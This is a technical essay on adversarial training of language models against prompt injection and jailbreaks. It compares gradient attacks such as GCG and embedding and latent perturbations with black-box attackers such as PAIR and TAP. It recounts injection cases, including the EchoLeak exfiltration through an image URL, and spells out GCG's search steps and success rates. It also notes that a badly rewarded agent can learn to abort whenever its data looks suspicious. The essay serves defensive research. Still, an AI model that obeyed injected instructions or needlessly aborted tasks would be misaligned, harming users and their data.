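# White-box gradient attacks and black-box learned attackers as adversaries in robustness training

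## Prompt injection, adversarial training and what each attacker can see

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an instruction whose source has no authority to give it. The danger is greatest for agents, which are language models connected to tools for reading mail, browsing the web, running code or moving money. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, illustrate prompt injection with an email assistant. The attacker, who needs only the user's email address, sends a message with a friendly line about a meeting and then an instruction to forward every email in the inbox to an outside address. When the user asks the assistant to read the latest message, it uses its forwarding function to forward the emails to that address.

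That example was hypothetical in 2024. In 2025 the security firm Aim Security found a working version in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. *EchoLeak* (2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions. When an employee later asks Copilot about some internal matter, Copilot retrieves the email along with the documents it needs. Following the hidden instructions, Copilot writes confidential data into the web address of an image. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the data out without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, fixed it and reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

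Adversarial training is one defence against prompt injection, in which the developer attacks the model during training and updates it to withstand the attacks. Some developers compute the attacks from the model's own gradients, which measure how small changes to its inputs or internal values would change its output. Others have a second language model write attacks as text and observe how the target responds. It is an open question whether robustness to gradient-based attacks protects a model against text that an outsider could write.

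### Who may instruct the model

The developer of an application built on a language model writes a system message, the user types a request, and tools return web pages, files and emails that strangers may have written. Software joins all of this into one string for the model, with special markers between the parts. Wallace and colleagues argued that injections work because models often gave the developer's instructions the same priority as text from strangers. They proposed an instruction hierarchy that ranks the system message highest, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier outputs, and tool outputs last.

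OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, has a finer ranking. Root rules come first, followed by system-level rules (which only OpenAI can set), developer messages, user messages and default guidelines. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some to them. For example, a user who asks an agent to work through a to-do list in a file delegates authority to that list.

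In a direct injection, the user types the injected text, for instance to make a car dealer's chatbot sell a car for a dollar. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in third-party data such as a web page, an email or a tool output, and the user is usually the victim. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt the user writes to get a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse.

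The ranking matters when instructions conflict. A web page that invites readers to click for the basketball score does no harm to an agent looking for that score. When an instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, Wallace and colleagues want the model to ignore it if possible, and to refuse only if it cannot proceed. For their training data, they simplified this by treating every instruction in a web page or tool output as one to ignore. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar simplification by assuming that the agent knows which parts of its input are untrusted and never needs to follow instructions in them.

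Training gives an ordinary language model a tendency to follow this ranking, but nothing in its architecture enforces it, so an attacker can look for text that overcomes the tendency.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The usual formulation comes from work on image classifiers. In the notation of Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, the developer tries to solve

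$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}\big(p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The model's weights, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The pair (x, y) is an input and the output the developer wants for it, drawn from a distribution q, and 𝔼 is the average over such pairs. The attacker changes the input by δ, chosen from the set Δ of available changes. The term p_θ(y | x + δ) is the probability that the model gives the wanted output for the altered input. The loss ℒ grows as the model does worse.

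In the formula's inner step, the attacker holds the weights fixed and searches for the change to the input that raises the loss most. In the outer step, the developer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed input. The two steps then repeat.

An attacker's access to the model affects both Δ and how well the attacker can search it. In an embedding attack, x is a list of vectors that represent the input tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and δ shifts those vectors. Δ is often a ball of radius ε around the original, though Hu and colleagues set no radius and limit only the number of steps. For an injection in an email, the plus sign means insertion, so δ is a string inserted into the message and Δ contains every string that fits there. Nobody can search either set completely, so the best result an attacker finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. A model that withstands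 a weak attacker may therefore have a much worse failure elsewhere in Δ.

A stronger search does not close the second gap, which arises because the developer can average only over a finite set of examples, not the whole distribution q. Hu and colleagues argue that this explains why a model with jailbreak defences can resist an elaborately optimised string but comply when the user translates the same request or puts it in the past tense.

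### Why refusal is enough for one problem only

The desired output is easy to specify for jailbreaks because the content itself is harmful, so a refusal is correct whatever prompt is used to elicit that content. Hu and colleagues use a loss in which the attacker raises the probability of a harmful answer and lowers that of a refusal, while the developer does the opposite.

An injected instruction may concern an action, such as forwarding an email, that is acceptable when the user requests it but not when the request comes from the email itself. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a public attack competition with scenarios built to exploit this. In one, a user asks for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contains an instruction to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An agent that refuses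 to continue blocks the attack but leaves the user without a summary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write that the agent must ignore the injected string and keep using the benign data around it.

Models are trained towards different targets for prompt injections and jailbreaks. For injections, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained a model on web pages containing injected text to give the answer it would have given without that text. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's later system for training an attacker and its targets together. In that system, the defending model earns reward under a jailbreak for refusing or giving a safe partial answer, but under an injection it has to ignore the malicious instruction and solve the original task.

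A badly chosen reward can undo this. He et al. warn that an agent given a single score for a whole run can learn to abort whenever its data looks suspicious. A training method that works against jailbreaks may therefore reduce successful injections by making the agent useless, so its success against jailbreaks is only indirect evidence about agents.

### Measuring attacks and their cost

Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test cases in which the attack reaches its goal. The number means little without the number of attempts allowed. With N test cases and k attempts at each, the usual definition is

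$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{\text{cases in which at least one of } k \text{ attempts succeeds}}{N}$$

The security technologist Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, relays figures from an indirect injection benchmark. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the ASR was 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol it was 3.1% and 20.0%. Someone who set Sol's one-attempt figure beside Opus 5's fifteen-attempt figure would think the models were close, when at equal attempts they differ by a factor of ten or more. (Opus 5 led that comparison in July 2026. By September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) named Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model on the benchmark.)

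The attack success rate for a single attempt does not determine the rate for many attempts. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once in over 99% of cases. Evidently some cases take far fewer attempts than others, or the attempts are too similar to be independent.

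Some reports divide by attempts instead of by cases. Dziemian and colleagues count successful attacks over all attempts, which gives between 0.5% and 8.5% for the 13 models in their competition. Anthropic allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment but reported the ASR per attack, which was 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with its safeguards on. If the attacker used all its attempts and the successes were spread evenly, it succeeded more than once in every environment. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) find that many published ASR comparisons rely on measurements that aren't comparable.

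Lowering ASR can also make an agent less useful, so two further measures track usefulness. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of user tasks it completes when its data contains an injection. An agent that halted at every email would have an ASR of zero but score poorly on both measures.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knew. A static attack is a fixed text written without reference to the target's responses. An adaptive attack is either designed for the particular defence or revised after testing against it. He et al. separate these two senses of "adaptive" because an attacker may know how a defence works without being able to test against it, or the reverse.

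In Chen and colleagues' tests, a model's measured robustness depended heavily on the attacker. They trained a small Llama model with Meta-SecAlign, an existing method that uses simple simulated injections. On basic instruction-following tasks, six static templates together reached an attack success rate of 1.8%. A search attacker, a language model that repeatedly rewrites its attacks using feedback, reached 89.1% within 800 attempts. The gap comes partly from the extra tries and partly from the use of feedback, but these two figures don't show how much each contributed. After 6,000 injections failed against one assistant, the programmer Willison (2026) commented that this was no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker.

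### What each attacker can see

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and see outputs. Some see the probabilities the model assigned to each token, and others see only the generated text.

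The table applies these distinctions to the attackers that matter for training. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses gradients to choose token replacements in an attack string. A latent attack perturbs activations, the intermediate values in the model's hidden layers. An RL attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and it is rewarded when the target fails.

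| Attacker | Weights | Gradients | Activations | Token probabilities | Output text | Queries or passes through the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | To check the result | About 256,000 for one 20-token string, from the settings Nasr and colleagues give |
| Embedding attack | Yes | Yes | Changes input vectors only | Yes | To check the result | One forward and one backward pass per step |
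| Latent attack | Yes | Yes | Changes hidden layers | Yes | To check the result | One forward and one backward pass per step |
| Search attacker | No | No | No | Not needed | Yes | Up to 800 per case in Chen and colleagues' tests |
| RL attacker | No | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | About 15,000 to train one attacker, then 10 per case, in the same tests |
| Ordinary outsider | No | No | No | Rarely | Sometimes | As many as the channel allows |

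*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which 839 people tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. The contestants could not see the assistant's output, its system prompt or the exact names of its tools, but they knew which defences were running and learned after each attempt which stages their email had passed. They made 461,640 attempts, an average of about 550 each.

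Contestants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe had more information. They saw the conversation leading up to the attack, the exact action they had to cause and the agent's response. The organisers call this more permissive than real conditions and treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. OpenAI's GPT-Red attacker was realistically limited to changing one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but it often received token log-likelihoods (the logarithms of the token probabilities), which an ordinary email sender would not.

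The developer of a closed model holds its weights and, during training, also knows where each injection sits. An outsider who attacks the same model through an email usually has neither advantage, so gradient attacks are a somewhat unrealistic test of the finished model. The developer can still use them in training, along with any other adversary it has the resources to run. The aim is a model that withstands text outsiders can write, and training against an attacker with more access is not obviously a better way to achieve that.

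Gradients show an attacker in which direction to change the input, whereas a black-box attacker may learn only that an attempt failed. Perturbing embeddings also takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training, which makes continuous methods attractive, and Zhang and Birrell (2026) build on these methods in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. But Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend attackers that work in text directly. Chen and colleagues add that gradient-built strings tend to be unreadable, so a filter for improbable text can catch them. Tool calls make gradient attacks on agents difficult even for a developer with full access, because gradients do not pass through a web search or a database query, and methods built for single-turn inputs do not directly apply.

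Open weights change what outsiders can do. Anyone who downloads a model can run GCG on it privately, with no limit on queries, and send the result to an agent built on that model. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker without the weights, yet they publish the weights of their defended model, so an agent built on that release falls outside the assumption. (They do report improved robustness to GCG.)

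Against a closed model, the same outsider has to compute an attack on an open model and hope it transfers. Hu and colleagues found that GCG strings transferred between models less often than prompts sampled from a generative text model. Human-written attacks can transfer widely. Dziemian and colleagues identified strategies that worked across 21 of 41 scenarios and several model families. They also released 95 attacks that succeeded against the open-weight model Qwen but not against any closed model. Because that set contains only attacks that failed to transfer, it doesn't measure how often such failures occur.

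## How attackers with access to the model's internals work

A developer who holds a model's weights can attack the text of a prompt, the vectors that represent the text, or the hidden layers that process those vectors. Researchers have built training methods around all three, each pairing an inner loop that searches for the attack with an outer loss that the developer lowers. The inner loop usually takes most of the compute, because the search has to run again as the model changes.

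Researchers designed most of these methods to defend against jailbreaks, so the developer trains the model to refuse. To defend against prompt injections, a developer could use the same methods but restrict the attack to the untrusted part of the input and train the model to complete the user's original task instead of refusing.

### GCG: improving a string one token at a time

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG. The attacker appends a string of tokens to a harmful request, then repeatedly swaps single tokens to make the string more effective.

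The attacker first needs a number to minimise. Aiming for one exact harmful answer would be too narrow, since many different answers would do. Zou and colleagues aim for the opening of the reply instead, a phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. They found that a model which starts this way tends to go on and comply. The restatement matters because a string could otherwise win an agreeable first word by telling the model to forget the request and do something harmless. If the input has n tokens and the target opening x* has H tokens, the loss is

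$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\left(x^{*}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\right)$$

A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 has 128,000²⁰ possible values, or about 10¹⁰². Ordinary gradient descent can't search this set, because there is no token halfway between two others.

GCG gets round this by writing each token as a one-hot vector, a list of 128,000 numbers that are all zero except for a 1 in that token's place. The model multiplies this list by its table of embeddings to get the token's vector. The loss is therefore a smooth function of the list, and the attacker can compute its gradient g. Replacing token a with token b at one position changes the loss by roughly

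$$\mathcal{L}(b) - \mathcal{L}(a) \approx g_b - g_a$$

Since g_a is the same for every replacement, the most promising tokens have the lowest g_b. One forward and backward pass gives this estimate for all 2.56 million possible swaps (20 positions times 128,000 tokens).

The estimate extends a straight line across a jump that may not be small, so it can be badly wrong. GCG uses it only to draw up a shortlist. One step runs as follows:

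1. Compute the gradient at every position in the string.
2. Keep the 256 tokens with the lowest gradient entries at each position, which leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. Draw 512 candidate strings at random, each with one of those swaps.
4. Run the model on every candidate and measure its actual loss.
5. Replace the current string with the candidate that has the lowest loss.

The best candidate replaces the current string even if its loss is higher, so the loss can rise for a while. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, testing 256,000 strings, or about 2 in every 10⁹⁷ possible strings.

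GCG considers replacements at every position at once, which makes it much more effective than AutoPrompt, an older method that picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. With the same number of tests and one optimised string per case, GCG made the open model Vicuna-7B produce an exact harmful text in 88% of cases, against 25% for AutoPrompt. Two other gradient methods, PEZ and GBDA, succeeded in none.

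The attacker can also sum the losses and gradients from several requests and several models to find one string that works for many of them. A longer search doesn't always help. When Zou and colleagues tried their strings on models outside the search, the success rate rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, apparently because the strings were overfitting to the models in the search.

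GCG has many variants. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists ones that add momentum to the gradient, change several tokens per step or aim for better transfer. The paper's own variant sometimes accepts a slightly worse string to help the search escape dead ends. On a small Llama model, it raised the single-run attack success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but there was no clear gain when GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful.

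The same study found that GCG did much worse on larger models, with its success rate falling from 62.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 4.0% at 20 billion. But the models came from three companies, and each run tested only about 20,000 strings, less than a tenth of the original budget. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no link between size and robustness within a model family. Differences in training may therefore explain more of the drop than size does.

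### R2D2: training against a pool of GCG strings

Mazeika and colleagues measured that GCG takes 20 minutes on an A100 (a data-centre graphics processor, or GPU) to build one string against a 7-billion-parameter model. Building new strings for every weight update would therefore take up nearly all of the training time. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), instead keeps a pool of 180 strings and improves them throughout training.

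In each round, the developer draws eight strings from the pool and improves each with five GCG steps against the current model. The developer then updates the weights using those eight strings. Every 50 rounds, a fifth of the pool starts afresh, which keeps the strings varied. Mazeika and colleagues ran 500 rounds with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big)}_{\text{away}} \; \underbrace{-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)}_{\text{toward}} \; + \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

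Here f_θ is the probability the model assigns to an output, x is the request with its attack string, and t is the opening the attacker wants. The away term makes that opening less likely, and the toward term makes a fixed refusal more likely. The last term is ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations. Without it, the model could lower its loss by refusing everything.

The pool saves a lot of computation. Over 500 rounds, the developer uses 4,000 updated strings. Building them from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would take about 1,300 GPU-hours. The whole R2D2 run took 128 GPU-hours (16 hours on eight A100s).

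In exchange, the model trains against a weaker attacker. Each place in the pool gets about 110 GCG steps over the whole run, compared with 500 in a full attack, and the resets discard some of that progress. All the strings also come from GCG, and Mazeika and colleagues saw smaller gains against attacks that work differently.

### Embedding attacks: CAT and CAPO

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) uses an attacker that adds a small vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token in the prompt instead of searching over tokens. Embeddings can take any value, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly.

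Each δᵢ has to stay inside a ball of radius ε. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average size of the model's token embeddings, depending on the model. The inner loop takes ten steps of projected gradient descent:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big[\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)\Big]$$

Here ŷ is the harmful answer and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only whether each coordinate should go up or down. The projection Π_ε then moves any vector that has left its ε-ball back to the edge. The resulting vectors generally match no token in the vocabulary, so an attacker could not type them into a chat window.

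Xhonneux and colleagues built two training methods on this inner loop. The first, CAT, has the outer loss

$$\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} \; + \; \underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}} \; \underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

where y is a refusal and (x_u, y_u) is a harmless request with a good answer.

CAT has the same three aims as R2D2, but its away term behaves differently. In R2D2, the push against the harmful answer is proportional to p/(1−p), where p is that answer's probability, so it fades as the answer becomes unlikely. CAT's away term pushes on log p with constant strength and has no minimum. Without a limit, it could keep lowering an already negligible probability at the expense of everything else. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs beyond which the toward and away terms have only a thousandth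 of their usual effect. They also tried R2D2's away term, but couldn't find a setting that left the model both robust and useful.

CAT needs a second dataset of ordinary conversations for its utility term, and training on that data may shift the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. The second method, CAPO, does without it. CAPO adapts identity preference optimisation (IPO), a technique for training a model to prefer one answer to another. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, whose weights are θ₀:

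$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

The quantity h measures how much stronger the new model's preference for refusing is under attack than the original model's is without an attack. Training minimises (h − 1/(2β))², which is smallest when h equals 1/(2β). This fixed target keeps the model from drifting further and further from the original. The developer chooses β, and a smaller β sets a higher target for h. In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, a smaller β or a larger ε gave more robustness and less utility.

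The frozen copy always receives the clean prompt. When Xhonneux and colleagues gave it the attacked prompt in a related version of the loss, training became unstable.

Later methods have kept the embedding attack and changed its limits, as Hu and colleagues did, or the training data around it.

### Latent adversarial training: attacking the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation further into the model. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. If f is the layers before the attack and g is the layers after it, then for an input x the model's normal output is g(f(x)), and its output under attack is g(f(x) + δ).

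Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, distinguish two versions. In the untargeted version, which Casper and colleagues had used earlier the same year, the attacker only tries to steer the model away from the desired output y:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The targeted version, which Sheshadri and colleagues introduced for this setting, has the attacker steer towards a particular bad output ỹ:

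$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big)$$

An untargeted attacker can succeed by making the model produce gibberish, so the developer may learn little about harmful answers. But it needs no examples of bad behaviour, so it can in principle cover failures that nobody foresaw. Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted training on Llama 3 8B. Untargeted training reduced general performance less and made the model about as robust, or slightly less robust, against most attacks. It was much less effective against GCG and against attacks that write the start of the model's answer for it.

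For jailbreaks, the attacker's loss and the developer's loss are mirror images. With c for the harmless answer and r for the harmful one, both under the perturbation, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r) - \log\big(1-P(c)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(c) - \log\big(1-P(r)\big)$$

The developer adds a third loss on benign prompts with no perturbation. This can be an ordinary fine-tuning loss or a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the penalty generally preserved the model's abilities better.

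They chose the layers by trial and error. Attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one, and they settled on four, spaced roughly evenly through the network (layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 in Llama 2 7B). The attacker optimises all four perturbations together, but each has its own limit on Euclidean length. The attacker perturbs only the prompt's tokens, because the attacker and the developer use different answers.

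The limit on length is harder to interpret in hidden layers. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the same distance can be routine in one direction and far outside the model's normal range in another. Sheshadri and colleagues tried different values of ε in each experiment. In a side experiment on making a model forget the Harry Potter books, they rescaled the space so that the limit followed the activations' natural spread, and trained small adapters instead of the full weights. The model forgot less but kept more of its general ability. Because they made both changes at once, it isn't clear which was responsible.

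Their main jailbreak experiments combined latent attacks with embedding attacks. The combined model's robustness is therefore not a measurement of the latent attack alone.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, try to reduce the computation the latent attack needs. They estimate that eight attack steps take about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training, so they compute the perturbation on a pruned copy of the model and then apply it to the full one. To make the copy, they score each neuron in the feed-forward blocks by multiplying its activation by its gradient, and remove the lowest-scoring quarter. This saves about 20% of the computation per training step.

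They also freeze the model and train only a small correction to its hidden states, with 0.0118% as many parameters. Together, the two changes save 29.6% on average but moderately reduce robustness. The correction has to cover several consecutive tokens at the end of the input, because when it covered only the last token, attention carried the perturbation in from the tokens before it. These experiments used language models as classifiers, so the savings may differ for models that write answers or call tools.

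### MixAT: perturbing a paraphrase

CAT's attacker never goes far from the original wording, because every perturbation stays in a small ball around the plain request. A paraphrase of the same request may lie well outside that ball. *MixAT* (2025) combines the two by paraphrasing the request first and then attacking the paraphrase's embeddings. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of x and B(0, ε) is a ball of radius ε around zero, the attacker can reach

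$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = R(x) + B(0,\varepsilon)$$

In MixAT, the attacker can perturb every paraphrase within a ball around it. DualAT, a simpler alternative, trains separately on unperturbed paraphrases and perturbed plain requests. MixAT generally produced the more robust models.

The paraphrases come from another language model, which rewrites each request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. Generating them costs less than a dollar per training run. By default, half the training batches start from paraphrases and half from plain requests. With too many paraphrases, the model can become less robust to plain harmful requests because it rarely sees them during training.

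*MixAT* also tests whether the developer needs to keep running the inner loop. A static version generated all its attacks against the original model before training began. With this version, the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack in a suite succeeded was 25% on Zephyr-7B, twice the 12.5% for ordinary MixAT. On Llama 3 8B the share was 52.5%, compared with 25%. Attacks against the old weights evidently become less useful for training as the model changes.

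### What the inner loops cost

Xhonneux and colleagues compare how much computation attacks need by counting passes through the model. Five GCG steps, as in one R2D2 round, take 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes per string. Each step uses 512 forward passes to test candidates and one more to compute the gradient. Their embedding attack takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes, about 128 times fewer in total.

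"Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks" reports 165,632,000 passes over a whole training run for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. Its headline figure, that R2D2 takes 299 times as much compute, matches the total for CAPO; the total for CAT would make it about 708 times. Both ratios assume 2,000 rounds of R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report using 500. Correcting only that would lower the CAPO ratio to about 75.

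Pass counts also exaggerate the practical difference because they ignore parallel computing. The model can process GCG's 512 candidates in parallel, but the steps of an embedding attack must run one after another. Sheshadri and colleagues counted over 700 times fewer passes for their combined embedding and latent method than for R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

The gap narrows further in money. *MixAT* gives these estimates for training Zephyr-7B, with R2D2's taken from the time that Mazeika and colleagues reported:

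| Method | Hardware | Training time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 8 A100s | 16 h | $192.0 |
| CAT | 2 A100s | 6 h 40 min | $20.0 |
| MixAT | 2 A100s | 4 h | $11.2 |
| Latent adversarial training | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 min | $8.3 |
| MixAT | 1 H200 | 2 h 5 min | $10.6 |
| MixAT with GCG strings | 1 H200 | 16 h | $80.2 |

MixAT used less compute than CAT here because it made 300 weight updates to CAT's 760, although each of its updates took longer on the same two A100s, about 48 seconds compared with 32.

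In the last row, adding GCG's search over tokens made training take nearly eight times as long, even though only 10% of the training samples contained GCG strings and the attacker ran 100 steps for each instead of the usual 500. On a 14-billion-parameter model, adding GCG raised the cost by a similar factor, from $30 to $243.

These sums are small, but so were the models, and costs rose roughly in line with model size in the same tests. An eightfold or tenfold difference would therefore matter to a company training a much larger model. Continuous attacks can also be made cheaper. Xhonneux and colleagues tried CAPO with one attack step instead of ten and got comparable robustness but slightly worse utility.

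### Reinforcement learning inside a gradient search

GCG and most of the training methods above use a harmful answer chosen in advance. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead. In one example, GCG found a string that gave Google's Gemma 7B a better than 60% chance of starting with the target opening. The attack had almost reached its stated goal, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. A model can also be very unlikely to produce the target opening and still give the harmful content in other words.

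Geisler and colleagues replace the fixed answer with a reward. Their attacker looks for an input x̃ that maximises the average harmfulness of whatever the model writes, as scored by a judge model. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates the gradient of that average from K sampled answers:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R(y)] \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[R(y_i)-\tfrac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(y_j)\Big]\,\nabla\log P_\theta(y_i\mid \tilde x)$$

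The attacker compares each answer's score R(yᵢ) with the average score of the other answers. It then makes answers that are more harmful than average more likely, and the rest less likely.

Few sampled answers are harmful at the start of an attack, so random sampling alone would give the search little to work with. Geisler and colleagues use up to four chosen answers at each step:

- the usual agreeable opening, extended into a longer answer
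- a random answer from the model
- the answer the model gives when it always picks the likeliest next token
- the likeliest harmful answer the attack has produced so far, once there is one

The rest of the algorithm is GCG. The attacker computes a gradient, shortlists token swaps, scores the candidate strings and keeps the best. Ordinary GCG is the special case where the fixed opening is the only answer. The same objective works with a projected gradient attack that relaxes the one-hot vectors and converts them back into tokens.

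With one string per request, the new objective raised GCG's attack success rate on Llama 3 8B from 35% to 73%. It raised the rate from 2% to 23% on a version of the model defended with circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal representations behind harmful answers. The rate on the defended model reached 50% when the attacker started from harmful answers that the undefended model had given, but that figure covers only requests where the attack on the undefended model had succeeded. A developer who tested the defence only with ordinary GCG would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

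This attack uses both reinforcement learning and gradients, so the two are not mutually exclusive. It still differs from an RL attacker because it optimises one input string at a time rather than the weights of a second model that writes the attacks.

Geisler and colleagues also tested which part of the algorithm needed the reward. On Llama 3 8B, they chose token swaps at random, without gradients, and used the REINFORCE objective only to pick the best candidate. This beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. Scoring candidates this way requires the probabilities that the target assigns to particular answers, but not its weights. An attacker with access to those probabilities could therefore run much of this "white-box" attack without the weights.

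## How attackers that can only query the model work

An attacker without gradients has to try a text, see how the target responds and try another. Search attackers do this with a language model whose weights stay fixed, and they start over on every new case. RL attackers usually train on many cases first, so they need only a few attempts on a new one. Nasr and colleagues describe both as a loop of four steps: propose candidates, score them, select the best and update. The update changes the collection of candidate texts and, in reinforcement learning, also the weights of the model that writes them.

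### Search attackers: PAIR, TAP and genetic search

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which one language model keeps revising a jailbreak until it works on another. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a prompt intended to draw out a particular piece of harmful content.
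2. The target answers the prompt without seeing any earlier attempts.
3. A judge, usually a third model, decides whether the answer contains the harmful content.
4. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the judge's score, and writes a revised prompt.

The attacker model sees the whole history of its attempts and has to assess its progress in words before each revision. Its instructions suggest one of three approaches: logical argument, appeals to authority or role-play. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel, each for at most three rounds, so an attack used at most 90 queries per request.

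Within that limit, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful requests against the open model Vicuna-13B, compared with 56% for GCG. Its successful searches took 10 queries on average, while GCG had a budget of about 256,000 per request. That average leaves out the failed searches. If each of those used all 90 queries, PAIR spent about 22 queries per success on Vicuna but about 2,200 on Llama 2, where it succeeded on only 4% of requests. (These results date from 2023 and 2024, and PAIR already failed on every request against Claude 2.)

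The judge affects both the search and the reported success rate. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, because it wrongly flagged only 7% of the answers that human experts considered harmless, though it missed 47% of those the experts counted as jailbreaks. Missing a jailbreak only makes the search run longer, but wrongly flagging a harmless answer ends the search with a prompt that doesn't work.

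*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turns PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. In its method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker model writes several variations of each prompt, and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers, and only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round.

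Branching mattered more than pruning for the success rate. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests, but on only 48% when the attacker model wrote a single variation each time. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12% of the full method's, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries.

Genetic search keeps a population of attack texts and uses a language model to mutate them. He et al. use a version with a MAP-Elites grid, which sorts candidates by their characteristics and keeps the best one in each cell, so a weak but unusual candidate can survive and lead to a better one later. Their search generates eight candidates in each of 31 generations and tries all of them, for a total of 248 attempts per task.

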